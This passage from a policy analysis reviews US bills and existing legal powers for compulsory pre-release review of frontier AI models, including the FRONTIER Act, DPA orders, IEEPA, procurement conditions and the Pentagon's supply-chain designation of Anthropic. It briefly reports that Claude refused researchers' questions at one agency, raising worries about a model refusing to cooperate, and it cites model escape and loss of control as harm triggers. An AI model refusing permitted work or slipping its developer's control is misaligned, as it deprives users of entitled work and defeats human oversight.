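An AI law on this model would give developers a date they could plan around and put the burden of proof on the government. But mistakes would be harder to undo than in merger review, where a court can order a merged company to sell a division, because no court can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

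Before selling a new drug, a company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and provide substantial evidence, normally from controlled trials, that it works. The company can't sell the drug without approval, even if the FDA misses its deadline for a decision.

Under a 1938 statute, an application to sell a new drug in the United States took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety data inadequate and repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a new drug could not be sold until the FDA approved it.

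A default-release rule kept thalidomide from general sale in the United States, but only because a determined reviewer could restart the review period. Someone drafting an AI statute would have to decide whether an incomplete submission pauses the agency's review period. If it does, the agency can delay a release for as long as it finds gaps in the paperwork, but if it doesn't, a developer can withhold information until the period ends.

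### Bills that require a review before release

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make testing compulsory without setting a pass mark. The Energy Department would run the tests, some of them classified. A developer would have to take part and, on request, hand over its model's code, training data and weights. It would have to comply before releasing the model, but poor test results would not block the release.

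Under the bill, Congress would not have to choose a threshold until it had seen test data from every large developer, which addresses the objection that capabilities are hard to measure. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to use the test results to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including any licensing requirements. The testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

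But the bill sets no deadline for a test. A developer that has not supplied material the department asked for may not release its model, so slow or repeated requests could delay a release for months. The bill seems meant to require only access and testing, but without a deadline it could work much like pre-approval. Developers would probably resist this bill more than one that had testers use the model on the company's own computers, because weights and training data are a company's most valuable secrets.

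Under the American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and Representative Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, 2026, the Commerce Department would define the covered models by regulation. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA information about training, safety tests and deployment plans, as well as access to the model before its first release and before the release of any substantially modified version. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

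As with merger notification, the bill would allow release if the government missed its deadline, which is 30 days and can be extended by another 30. If the NSA finished on time, release would generally depend on carrying out its recommendations. In merger law, an agency has to go to court if the companies won't agree to a change it wants, whereas under the bill the developer would have to make the change or find a way to challenge the NSA.

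The deadline therefore limits how long the NSA can take, but not necessarily how long a developer has to wait. Suppose a company submits a model on March 1 and the NSA sends its recommendations on April 29, the 60th day. If the changes take three months, the release moves to late July. A recommendation that no developer could meet, such as making a model impossible to jailbreak, would amount to a refusal. The measurement objection would apply much less to the bill if it limited recommendations to specific weaknesses that testers had demonstrated and could retest.

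Congress has considered both stronger and weaker arrangements. In the previous U.S. Congress, S. 5616 proposed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, certain chips and cloud computing. H.R. 9363, in a June version posted by the House Science Committee (2026), would instead write a federal testing center into law, which would protect it from a future administration that wanted to close it. The center would evaluate models only if their developers agreed.

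### Audits and emergency stops

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, relies on disclosure, private audits and emergency orders. A developer above the bill's compute threshold would have to publish a report on each new model, including its risk assessments, "before, or concurrently with" release. Officials might therefore see the results the same day the public gets the model.

Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they followed it. The audit requires little measurement of capability, because the auditor compares the company's conduct with what the company promised.

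The bill demands much more of the licensed verifiers that would assess the very largest developers at least every six months. They would judge whether a developer's safeguards keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The bill defines risk as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion and might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. The risk would be acceptable if the chance of disaster were 1%, an expected loss of $10 billion, but not if it were 3%, an expected loss of $30 billion. No existing test can distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance, so the measurement objection applies most to this part of the bill.

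Developers would choose and hire their own verifiers, which would give verifiers a reason to be lenient. But a verifier could lose its license if a model it had verified fell short, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The bill would protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm.

The bill doesn't expressly require a developer to follow a verifier's recommendations. The developer has 14 days to say what it has done or plans to do, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough. The Commerce Department could write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory.

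The government's strongest power under the FRONTIER Act is the emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." Because the order could cover internal use, it avoids Toner's objection to rules that apply only to release.

The bill's requirement that a risk be "imminent" is easier to meet than the word suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending." A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in specified ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A secretary could argue that a model able to take over hospital networks presents such a risk as soon as people can use it. On that reading, a pre-release test result could be enough to block the release.

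The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, based on a preliminary determination and without a technical assessment. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. Before a final order, courts could hear only constitutional claims. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on new findings.

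Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could thus stop a model for 135 days before the first renewal, even though the Act has no pre-approval requirement. Gottheimer's bill, whose main purpose is review before release, allows at most 60 days for an NSA review. However, most models would never be subject to an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act.

The bill would also prevent any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Only Commerce could impose such restrictions, through a set procedure.

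Anthropic has drafted a bill that sets similar harm thresholds but gives the executive branch much less power, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could block a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, and only if there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Other agencies could not suspend the model.

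The main difference from the FRONTIER Act is that Anthropic's draft would presumably let the model stay available until the judge ruled, while the FRONTIER Act would keep it off the market while the developer objected. Anthropic has an obvious interest in keeping models available during a dispute, since the administration forced two of its models off the market in June. But requiring a judge's consent would also protect smaller companies against an official with a grudge.

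The government would have difficulty meeting Anthropic's standard with current tests, which show what a model can do in a simulation, not how many people it is likely to hurt. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories has caused damage on that scale. The government could still use the power, because the draft covers foreseeable risk, but a judge would have no comparable past case to go by.

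The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a House bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, avoids most of these problems because its shutdown power applies only after something goes wrong. Developers would have to keep the technical ability to slow or shut down their models. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Officials can count deaths and damage without a benchmark. But the bill would not require anyone to examine a model before release, and a shutdown order cannot reach copies of an open model on other people's computers.

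Senate negotiators have discussed a bill that would impose a broad duty of care on AI companies and let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarizes a Reuters report based on Senate aides and others close to the talks. The duty would require companies to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. A developer could challenge a decision to block its model in federal court. As of September, the negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who would test models. Senator Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to work with government experts on the testing.

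Who runs the tests affects how useful the proposed blocking power would be. If companies ran them, officials would have to guard against half-hearted testing, and if the government ran them, it would need far more staff than CAISI has. Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act would assign a testing and verification process to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

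### Prior authorization

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the strictest system. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require companies to get authorization from a new cabinet-level department to develop or distribute certain advanced models, and approval before deploying them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until the department had set up rules and a process for reviewing models.

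The ban depends heavily on measurement. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or that could easily be modified to do so. Officials would have to decide which humans to compare the system with, how many tasks make a broad range, and what counts as an easy modification. Those choices could determine whether a developer faces criminal liability.

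Accounts of the bill also differ about hacking. Crowell & Moring list the ability to access secured systems without authorization among the criteria for superintelligence, while the sponsors' summary mentions unauthorized cyberattacks as a dangerous capability that the agency would ensure is removed from models. The difference matters because several released models can already take over a simulated corporate network. The ban would cover products now on sale if that ability alone made a model superintelligent. If it were only a capability to remove, developers could keep selling those models after weakening them.

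Supporters could reply that only prior authorization keeps a dangerous model from being built when officials are unsure whether it is dangerous, which matters most if the worst outcome is human extinction. The argument is coherent, but supporters would have to accept that officials would refuse many harmless models.

The table compares the main proposals. "Not reported" means that published accounts of a proposal do not give the detail.

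| Proposal | Covered models or companies | Tester | Time limits | Test for intervening | Decision-maker | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Models above 10^26 operations | Energy Department | None for a test | Failure to take part | No veto based on results | At least $1 million a day |
| American AI Security Act | Set by Commerce | NSA | 30 days plus 30, then default release | Recommendations not carried out | NSA | Not reported |
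| FRONTIER Act | Above 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger firms | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | Stops of 45 days, then 90, renewable | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | $10 million a day and up to 10 years in prison for defying a stop |
| Anthropic's draft | Very large models from firms with high AI revenue or research spending | Developers and registered evaluators | Evaluators report within 72 hours | Near-term risk above stated harm levels | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Not reported |
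| AI Kill Switch Act | $500 million in revenue and $100 million in training compute | None before release | Not reported | Loss of control, 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Homeland Security Secretary | $20 million a day for defying an order |
| Senate draft | Most advanced models | Disputed | Not reported | Model judged unsafe | Government, with court challenge | Not reported |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Advanced models, with a ban on superintelligence | New department | Pause until rules exist | No authorization or approval | New department | Dissolution of the company and up to 20 years in prison |

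Tom's Hardware reports the AI Kill Switch Act's financial trigger in *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, and Roll Call reports the fine in *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). MeriTalk reports the "corporate death penalty" in the Sanders–Casar bill, under which a company would lose its charter and have to dissolve.

Daily fines are a weaker deterrent than they look. A company that earns $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so a fine of $1 million a day would cost it less than 2% of its revenue. If a popular model brought in more than $1 million a day, the company could decide to release it and pay the fine. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets $1 million a day as the minimum, so the fine could be larger. Companies would find it harder to treat prison terms and court orders as a business expense.

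### Compulsory regimes already in operation

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a law that relies on companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies ways to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. These laws are evidence that a state can require safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers, but not that it can judge whether a model is safe to release.

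The European Union's AI Act goes further. The developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. The Commission can carry out its own evaluations and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but developers don't need its approval before releasing one. The EU adopted these rules without first settling how to measure every risk.

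According to Carvao, China requires providers of public-facing AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people to undergo a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before release. This shows that a large country can make review compulsory while its AI industry keeps growing. But the Chinese system is closely tied to censorship, and checking whether a chatbot gives forbidden answers is much easier than measuring how well a model can hack.

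### Prospects in the new Congress

Bills that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will expire, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The new Congress will be friendlier to a mandate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November elections. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That is weaker evidence of support for model review than it seems, because the question combined AI with data centers, which many people oppose for their effect on electricity bills.

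A Democratic House could pass a bill without Republican help. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. President Trump, who has kept his own review framework voluntary, could then veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Democrats would need at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to reach those totals.

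Those numbers make pre-approval very unlikely before 2029. When Sanders announced his bill in September, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called its support unclear because the full text had not been released. Narrower duties have a better chance. The FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, a Republican co-wrote the AI Kill Switch Act, and another Republican introduced the American AI Security Act with Gottheimer. The president's Super Intelligence Force is considering whether to require companies to report security breaches, so Congress and the White House might agree on some form of notification requirement.

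A review requirement could also become law as part of a larger bill that the president wants to sign. In November, members of both parties were trying to add chip export limits to the annual defense bill, and Lau and colleagues report that the House leaders of both parties supported the idea. Gottheimer's bill would fit that approach fairly well because it gives the main role to a Defense Department agency.

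Whether to override state laws may be the hardest point to negotiate. The FRONTIER Act, the Senate draft and Anthropic's draft would all override some of them, which appeals to developers that want one national rule. Many Democrats and safety groups object. When Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released an earlier draft in June that would have overridden state laws for three years, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called that part a "generational mistake," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

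Trahan has since been rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. Her version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, and more incident reporting. Obernolte, the original sponsor, had not agreed to these changes by the end of November, and Lau and colleagues note that Trahan may go ahead without him. Her version would probably be easier to pass in a Democratic House, but it gives Republicans less reason to accept a federal mandate, and she would need their votes to overcome a veto.

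## The president's existing powers over production, emergencies and procurement

An order that imposes duties on private companies needs a legal basis, so if Congress passes nothing, a president who wanted to make review binding would have to find the power in an existing statute. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. The June order would not prevent a president from making review binding, because its section 3(c) limits only what that section authorizes, and a president can replace one executive order with another.

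Lawyers disagree about how much authority existing statutes give the administration over frontier AI. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argue that the administration has no authority to mandate vetting of frontier models. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, published by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) in 2024, describes several powers as promising, including the Defense Production Act (DPA), emergency economic powers and conditions on federal funding.

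The two analyses disagree less than they appear to, since LawAI agrees that existing law could not support a comprehensive licensing system. It looks for powers that could achieve part of what such a system would, deliberately includes some that are unlikely to work, and only occasionally predicts how a court would rule. The answer also depends on what the president demands. A statute that lets officials ask for a report may not let them take a copy of the model or delay or forbid its release.

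### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 originally had seven titles. Congress let four of them expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Titles I, III and VII remain. The expired titles included Title II, the power to requisition property, which would have been the most natural basis for taking a model from an unwilling developer.

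*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes two main powers in Title I of the Act. The first lets the president require a company to fill the government's order before anyone else's. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software. The second is much broader and largely untested. It lets him require a company to accept a contract, and it lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense.

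In February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, warned that he might use the DPA to override Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Writing about this threat, Rozenshtein considers two orders the government might have issued. It could have demanded Claude without the contractual restrictions, which arguably changes only the terms of sale. Or it could have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safety limits, which looks more like an order for a new product.

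The Defense Production Act (DPA) doesn't clearly say that the government can order a product the company doesn't make. Commerce Department regulations let a company reject a priority order for an item it doesn't supply, unless the department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein also notes that in 2016 a magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone. The government would have a stronger case under the DPA, which expressly grants some power to compel companies, but he thinks courts might still resist forced retraining. A reviewer who told a developer to retrain a model before release would face the same difficulty.

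A demand to submit a finished but unreleased model falls between Rozenshtein's two cases. The developer has already built the model, so officials would not be asking for new work, but no customer can buy it yet. The government's argument would be stronger once the developer had offered the model to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, because officials could then demand the same product and ask to be served first.

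However, a priority order would not make the developer delay the model's release. A company could give the National Security Agency access in the morning and release the model to everyone that afternoon. Serving the government first delays other customers only when the company lacks the computing power to serve them all.

To hold back a release, the president would need the allocation power in Title I of the Defense Production Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must first find that a material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. A model is hardly scarce, since its developer can copy it at almost no cost, and officials would be restricting it because too many people could get it.

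LawAI describes two ways the government could use the scarcity of computing power to create a partial licensing system. It could allocate advanced chips only to companies that met its licensing requirements, or order other companies to put different work ahead of dangerous models. LawAI calls this approach unprecedentedly aggressive and thinks it unlikely.

The pandemic offers only limited support for such a plan. LawAI says that no administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War, but Rozenshtein says that both the Trump and Biden administrations used it to redirect medical supplies. A 2020 rule that barred exports of certain masks and gloves without federal approval supports Rozenshtein's account. The rule did keep goods from willing buyers, but those goods were scarce and American hospitals needed them.

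An order can be effective even if a court later strikes it down. Defying one is a crime, so a developer would probably comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend it within days. Rozenshtein adds that Hegseth needed only a threat credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior. A developer might likewise accept a review rather than test in court what Title I allows.

### Incentives and information

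Title III of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the president use loans, purchase commitments and other incentives, rather than orders, to expand production that national defense requires. In October 2026 the administration said it would use the DPA to spend $150 million on raising gasoline and diesel output, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. A loan for a data center could require the borrower to submit its models for review, but a developer that disliked the condition could borrow elsewhere.

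Title VII of the Defense Production Act is more useful for a mandate. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when he needs it to administer the Act. President Biden's 2023 executive order did not name section 705, but LawAI infers that the order's reporting requirement rested on it. The order required developers of powerful models to report test results, how they trained the models, who possessed the weights, and how they protected the training process and the weights from theft or tampering.

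Critics said that the DPA is about production rather than restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. LawAI finds both arguments legally weak but concedes that Biden's use of section 705 was unusual. Biden required ongoing reports, while the Commerce Department normally uses the section for one-time industry surveys. It last surveyed AI in 1994. A more typical example is the department's survey of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing, which Newsroom America listed in November 2026. No court ruled on Biden's reporting duty before President Trump rescinded the order.

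A duty to report is still the easiest one to defend. Section 705 is about collecting information, the government has used it that way for decades, and a company that files a report keeps control of its model and its release date. Requiring a company to run new tests is harder to justify than asking for results it already has, because officials would be directing its work.

Requiring developers to hand over a model would take a broader reading of section 705. The best argument for it is probably that the section also lets officials inspect a company's property, and that testing a model on the developer's own computers is a kind of inspection. Ball and Frazier would object that Congress gave Title VII a marginal role, and that its inspections are meant to find weak points in wartime supply chains, which is not the purpose of a hacking test. Supporters could answer that the Act's definition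 of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, and that a hacking test serves that purpose. Their argument is plausible, but it stretches a power that agencies have used mainly for questionnaires.

Section 705 gives even less support for a veto, because it lets the government collect information about a model but not forbid its release. An agency might require developers to report 30 days before release, which would create a short waiting period. But it would have to explain why it needed the information that early, and disliking the answers would not entitle it to extend the wait.

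### Whether the DPA is in force

Most of the DPA is temporary. Its main powers lapsed from October to November 2025, and Congress has since extended them for short periods. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the August text of a stopgap measure, moved their expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. Trump signed the measure in early September, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* lists defense production among the authorities it extended. The temporary powers were therefore still in force in early December, days before they were due to expire.

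Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (December 3, 2026) reports that the White House budget office was preparing for another stopgap measure that would run to March 31. That measure could easily extend the DPA again, but a review program that depended on section 705 would risk losing its legal authority every time Congress missed a deadline.

The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the DPA's few permanent provisions, which include section 708 but not section 705. Section 708 lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies and protects those companies from antitrust suits. LawAI suggests that developers could use such an agreement to adopt common safety standards or even to pause development. If the DPA lapsed, the president could still approve a voluntary review scheme but could no longer use section 705 to compel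 reports.

Under its own statute, the Federal Trade Commission can study an industry and require companies to disclose confidential information without accusing them of anything. LawAI thinks the commission could also sue developers whose careless releases were likely to injure consumers, then negotiate settlements that required outside audits. Bringing these cases one company at a time would take years, and LawAI found little sign in 2024 that the commission wanted to do this.

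A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the DPA until September 2031 but narrow Title I so that the president could use priority orders only during a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April. The bill would rule out routine use of Title I for AI review, but it would not stop a president who declared an emergency from using it for that purpose.

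### Emergency economic powers

Presidents have declared 71 emergencies under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, by LawAI's count, and in 65 of them relied wholly or mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). IEEPA lets the president investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, but only to deal with a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad.

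The president could easily name a foreign threat. In 2015 President Barack Obama declared an emergency over cyberattacks from abroad, and Biden's 2023 order relied on it to seek identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. IEEPA is harder to apply to an American company that releases a model to American users. LawAI suggests requiring developers to undergo safety evaluations before they sell access abroad. Since large developers sell worldwide, most would probably accept the evaluation rather than lose their foreign customers. But a developer could release a model at home first, and the review would then come too late to give American defenders a head start.

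IEEPA also excludes personal communications and "information or informational materials," a phrase that covers publications and films. In 2020, federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia relied on these exclusions when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. LawAI considers it uncertain whether the exclusion for informational materials covers a model's weights. A developer would argue that a chatbot's answers are information too. The government would answer that weights are instructions for a computer rather than something people read.

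In February 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The government had relied on the president's power under the Act to "regulate" imports. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that a power to regulate does not ordinarily include a power to tax.

This ruling leaves some room for AI review under IEEPA. The statute expressly mentions prohibiting transactions, so a president who barred foreign sales of an unreviewed model would have firmer text to rely on than he had for tariffs. He would still need a foreign interest in each transaction and a way around the statute's exclusion for information. Ball and Frazier dismiss IEEPA in a sentence as a stretched interpretation that courts would probably reject. Their dismissal seems right for a general review mandate but too hasty for a rule limited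 to foreign customers.

The Communications Act of 1934 is a much weaker basis for binding review. After the president proclaims a war or national emergency, section 606(c) lets him close or take control of radio stations and certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation. LawAI says these devices could arguably include the computers in a data center. But the section applies to devices suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles, a description that fits servers poorly. Shutting down a data center would also cut off every service running there without revealing anything about the new model. LawAI thinks the power is unlikely to be used for AI and that such use would be unprecedented.

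### The major questions doctrine

All these readings apply old statutes to something Congress did not have in mind. Courts have a rule for such cases, called the major questions doctrine. When the executive branch claims a power of great economic or political importance, it must show that Congress clearly granted that power, not just that the statute can plausibly be read that way.

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the major questions doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from shifting electricity generation away from coal. The Court stressed that the agency had found a sweeping power in a rarely used provision, and that Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar program. A president who used the Defense Production Act to license AI models would invite the same criticisms. Congress has several bills on AI review before it, and a judge could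 easily take them as a sign that Congress has not yet granted the power.

The size of the demand matters partly because of the major questions doctrine. A reporting duty places little burden on developers, so a court might not consider it a major question. A court would almost certainly apply the doctrine to a power to keep a leading company's main product off the market. Compulsory access to a model for a few weeks is a closer case, particularly if the developer could release the model on schedule whatever the tests showed.

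Rozenshtein points out that the government has a better argument under the DPA than under most statutes, because Congress plainly meant it to let presidents direct parts of the economy. But he thinks the argument weakens as a demand moves away from priority access to existing products. He also describes the tariff ruling as an application of the doctrine, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on it. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough, and three justices dissented. It is therefore uncertain how strictly the Court would apply the doctrine to an order that a president defended on national security grounds.

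Because of these obstacles, Ball and Frazier propose a voluntary period of two or three weeks in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test a model before general release. If the tests revealed a serious threat, the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, could draw on an existing fund to help states, companies and others protect their networks. The director would first have to find that a specific significant incident was likely to occur imminently. The plan relies on the government's power to respond to what it learns, so it needs no new power over developers. But it offers no remedy if a developer declines to take part.

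### Conditions on federal contracts

The government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the policy group that wants financial thresholds for review, has proposed making review a condition of federal contracts. Under the Procurement Act, the president can set government-wide purchasing policies if they have a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient purchasing. LawAI calls this a lenient standard and expects courts to uphold safety conditions in AI contracts.

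How lenient it is probably depends on what the condition covers. An agency that wants to test a model before using it is acting like any careful buyer. LawAI also suggests a clause that would bar a contractor from publishing any sufficiently advanced model until the model had passed a review, even if the government never bought it. Such a clause would work much like pre-approval for every developer with a federal contract, but its link to efficient purchasing is weaker.

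Court rulings on an earlier mandate suggest that LawAI is too optimistic about the broader clause. In 2022 and early 2023, three federal appeals courts refused to let the Biden administration enforce a requirement that contractors' employees be vaccinated against COVID-19. They doubted that Congress had meant the Procurement Act to support such a public health rule. A developer could make the same argument against a clause governing products it sells to other customers.

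### The supply-chain designation of Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how much pressure the government can apply through procurement. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). When the two sides could not agree on limits to military use, Hegseth ended the relationship and, on March 3, 2026, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The designation let the Pentagon bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in defense work.

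Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On August 27, a federal judge in California struck down the supply chain risk designation made under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defense procurement statute. That statute concerns the danger that an "adversary" will compromise a sensitive system. The judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). A permanent injunction blocks that designation.

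The other designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, or FASCSA, which covers manipulation by "any person." On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the statute doesn't require hostile intent, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority also attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public advocacy. The Pentagon skipped procedures the statute requires before an exclusion, but the court considered that error harmless.

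According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The court found it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that a model might refuse to cooperate during a real operation. The dissenting judge thought that FASCSA requires malicious intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reported on November 13 that Anthropic had challenged the decision but that the designation remained in force.

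The appeals court also resolved ambiguity in the government's favor because national security was at stake. This is almost the reverse of the major questions doctrine, under which ambiguity counts against the government. A case about compulsory review could therefore depend on how the court classified it. Judges would probably defer to a decision about which software the Pentagon can trust, but require clear authorization from Congress if the same officials tried to control what a company sells to the public.

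National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use FASCSA against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. A future administration might go further and exclude a developer for refusing review, arguing that it cannot trust a model it has not tested. That argument would be fairly strong for a model the Pentagon wanted to use, but much weaker for a consumer product that no agency had bought. The California ruling would also help a developer that could show officials were punishing it for its opinions.

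### Who escapes

Contract conditions and designations don't stop a company from releasing a model to the public. A developer willing to give up federal sales can ignore both. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms despite a $200 million contract and a threat to use the DPA. A start-up with no federal customers or a foreign company that publishes open-weight models would have even less to lose.

LawAI suggests closing part of this gap by barring federal contractors from doing business with developers that refuse the conditions. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all have large federal contracts, and other American developers rent computing power from them, so the rule could reach almost the whole domestic industry. LawAI calls the idea novel and aggressive but thinks it would probably survive in court. The vaccine cases and the tariff ruling make that less certain. As the rule reached more of the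 industry, it would look less like a purchasing policy, and a court would be more likely to ask whether Congress had authorized it.

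## Export controls and the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models already on the market, and the company switched them off the same day. The order relied on export control law, which restricts what Americans may send abroad or share with foreigners. Officials had published no benchmark or threshold for such an order.

### How export controls work

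The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules.

The act, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 50* (2021), defines an export as either sending an item out of the country "in any manner" or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call the second a deemed export. If a California employer lets an Indian engineer on a work visa read a controlled chip design, the law treats the employer as having exported the design to India. Permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

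These definitions don't cover a sale by an American company to an American customer in the United States. The act also regulates "in-country transfers," but that term refers to a change of user or use within a foreign country.

BIS usually controls an item by putting it on a public list. It can also send a single company a confidential letter requiring a license for a particular export. These "is informed" letters take effect immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, sometimes before issuing a public rule. Other departments review license applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letters don't necessarily go through the same process (S&P Global, 2026).

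The regulations exempt published technology and software. Openly released weights presumably qualify, because anyone can download them. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended controls to the weights of some advanced models, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes that the Biden rule also did not cover open-weight models, since nobody can contain a file after it is published. Commerce could narrow the exemption for published material by regulation, as it did in 2020 for certain computer files used to make guns.

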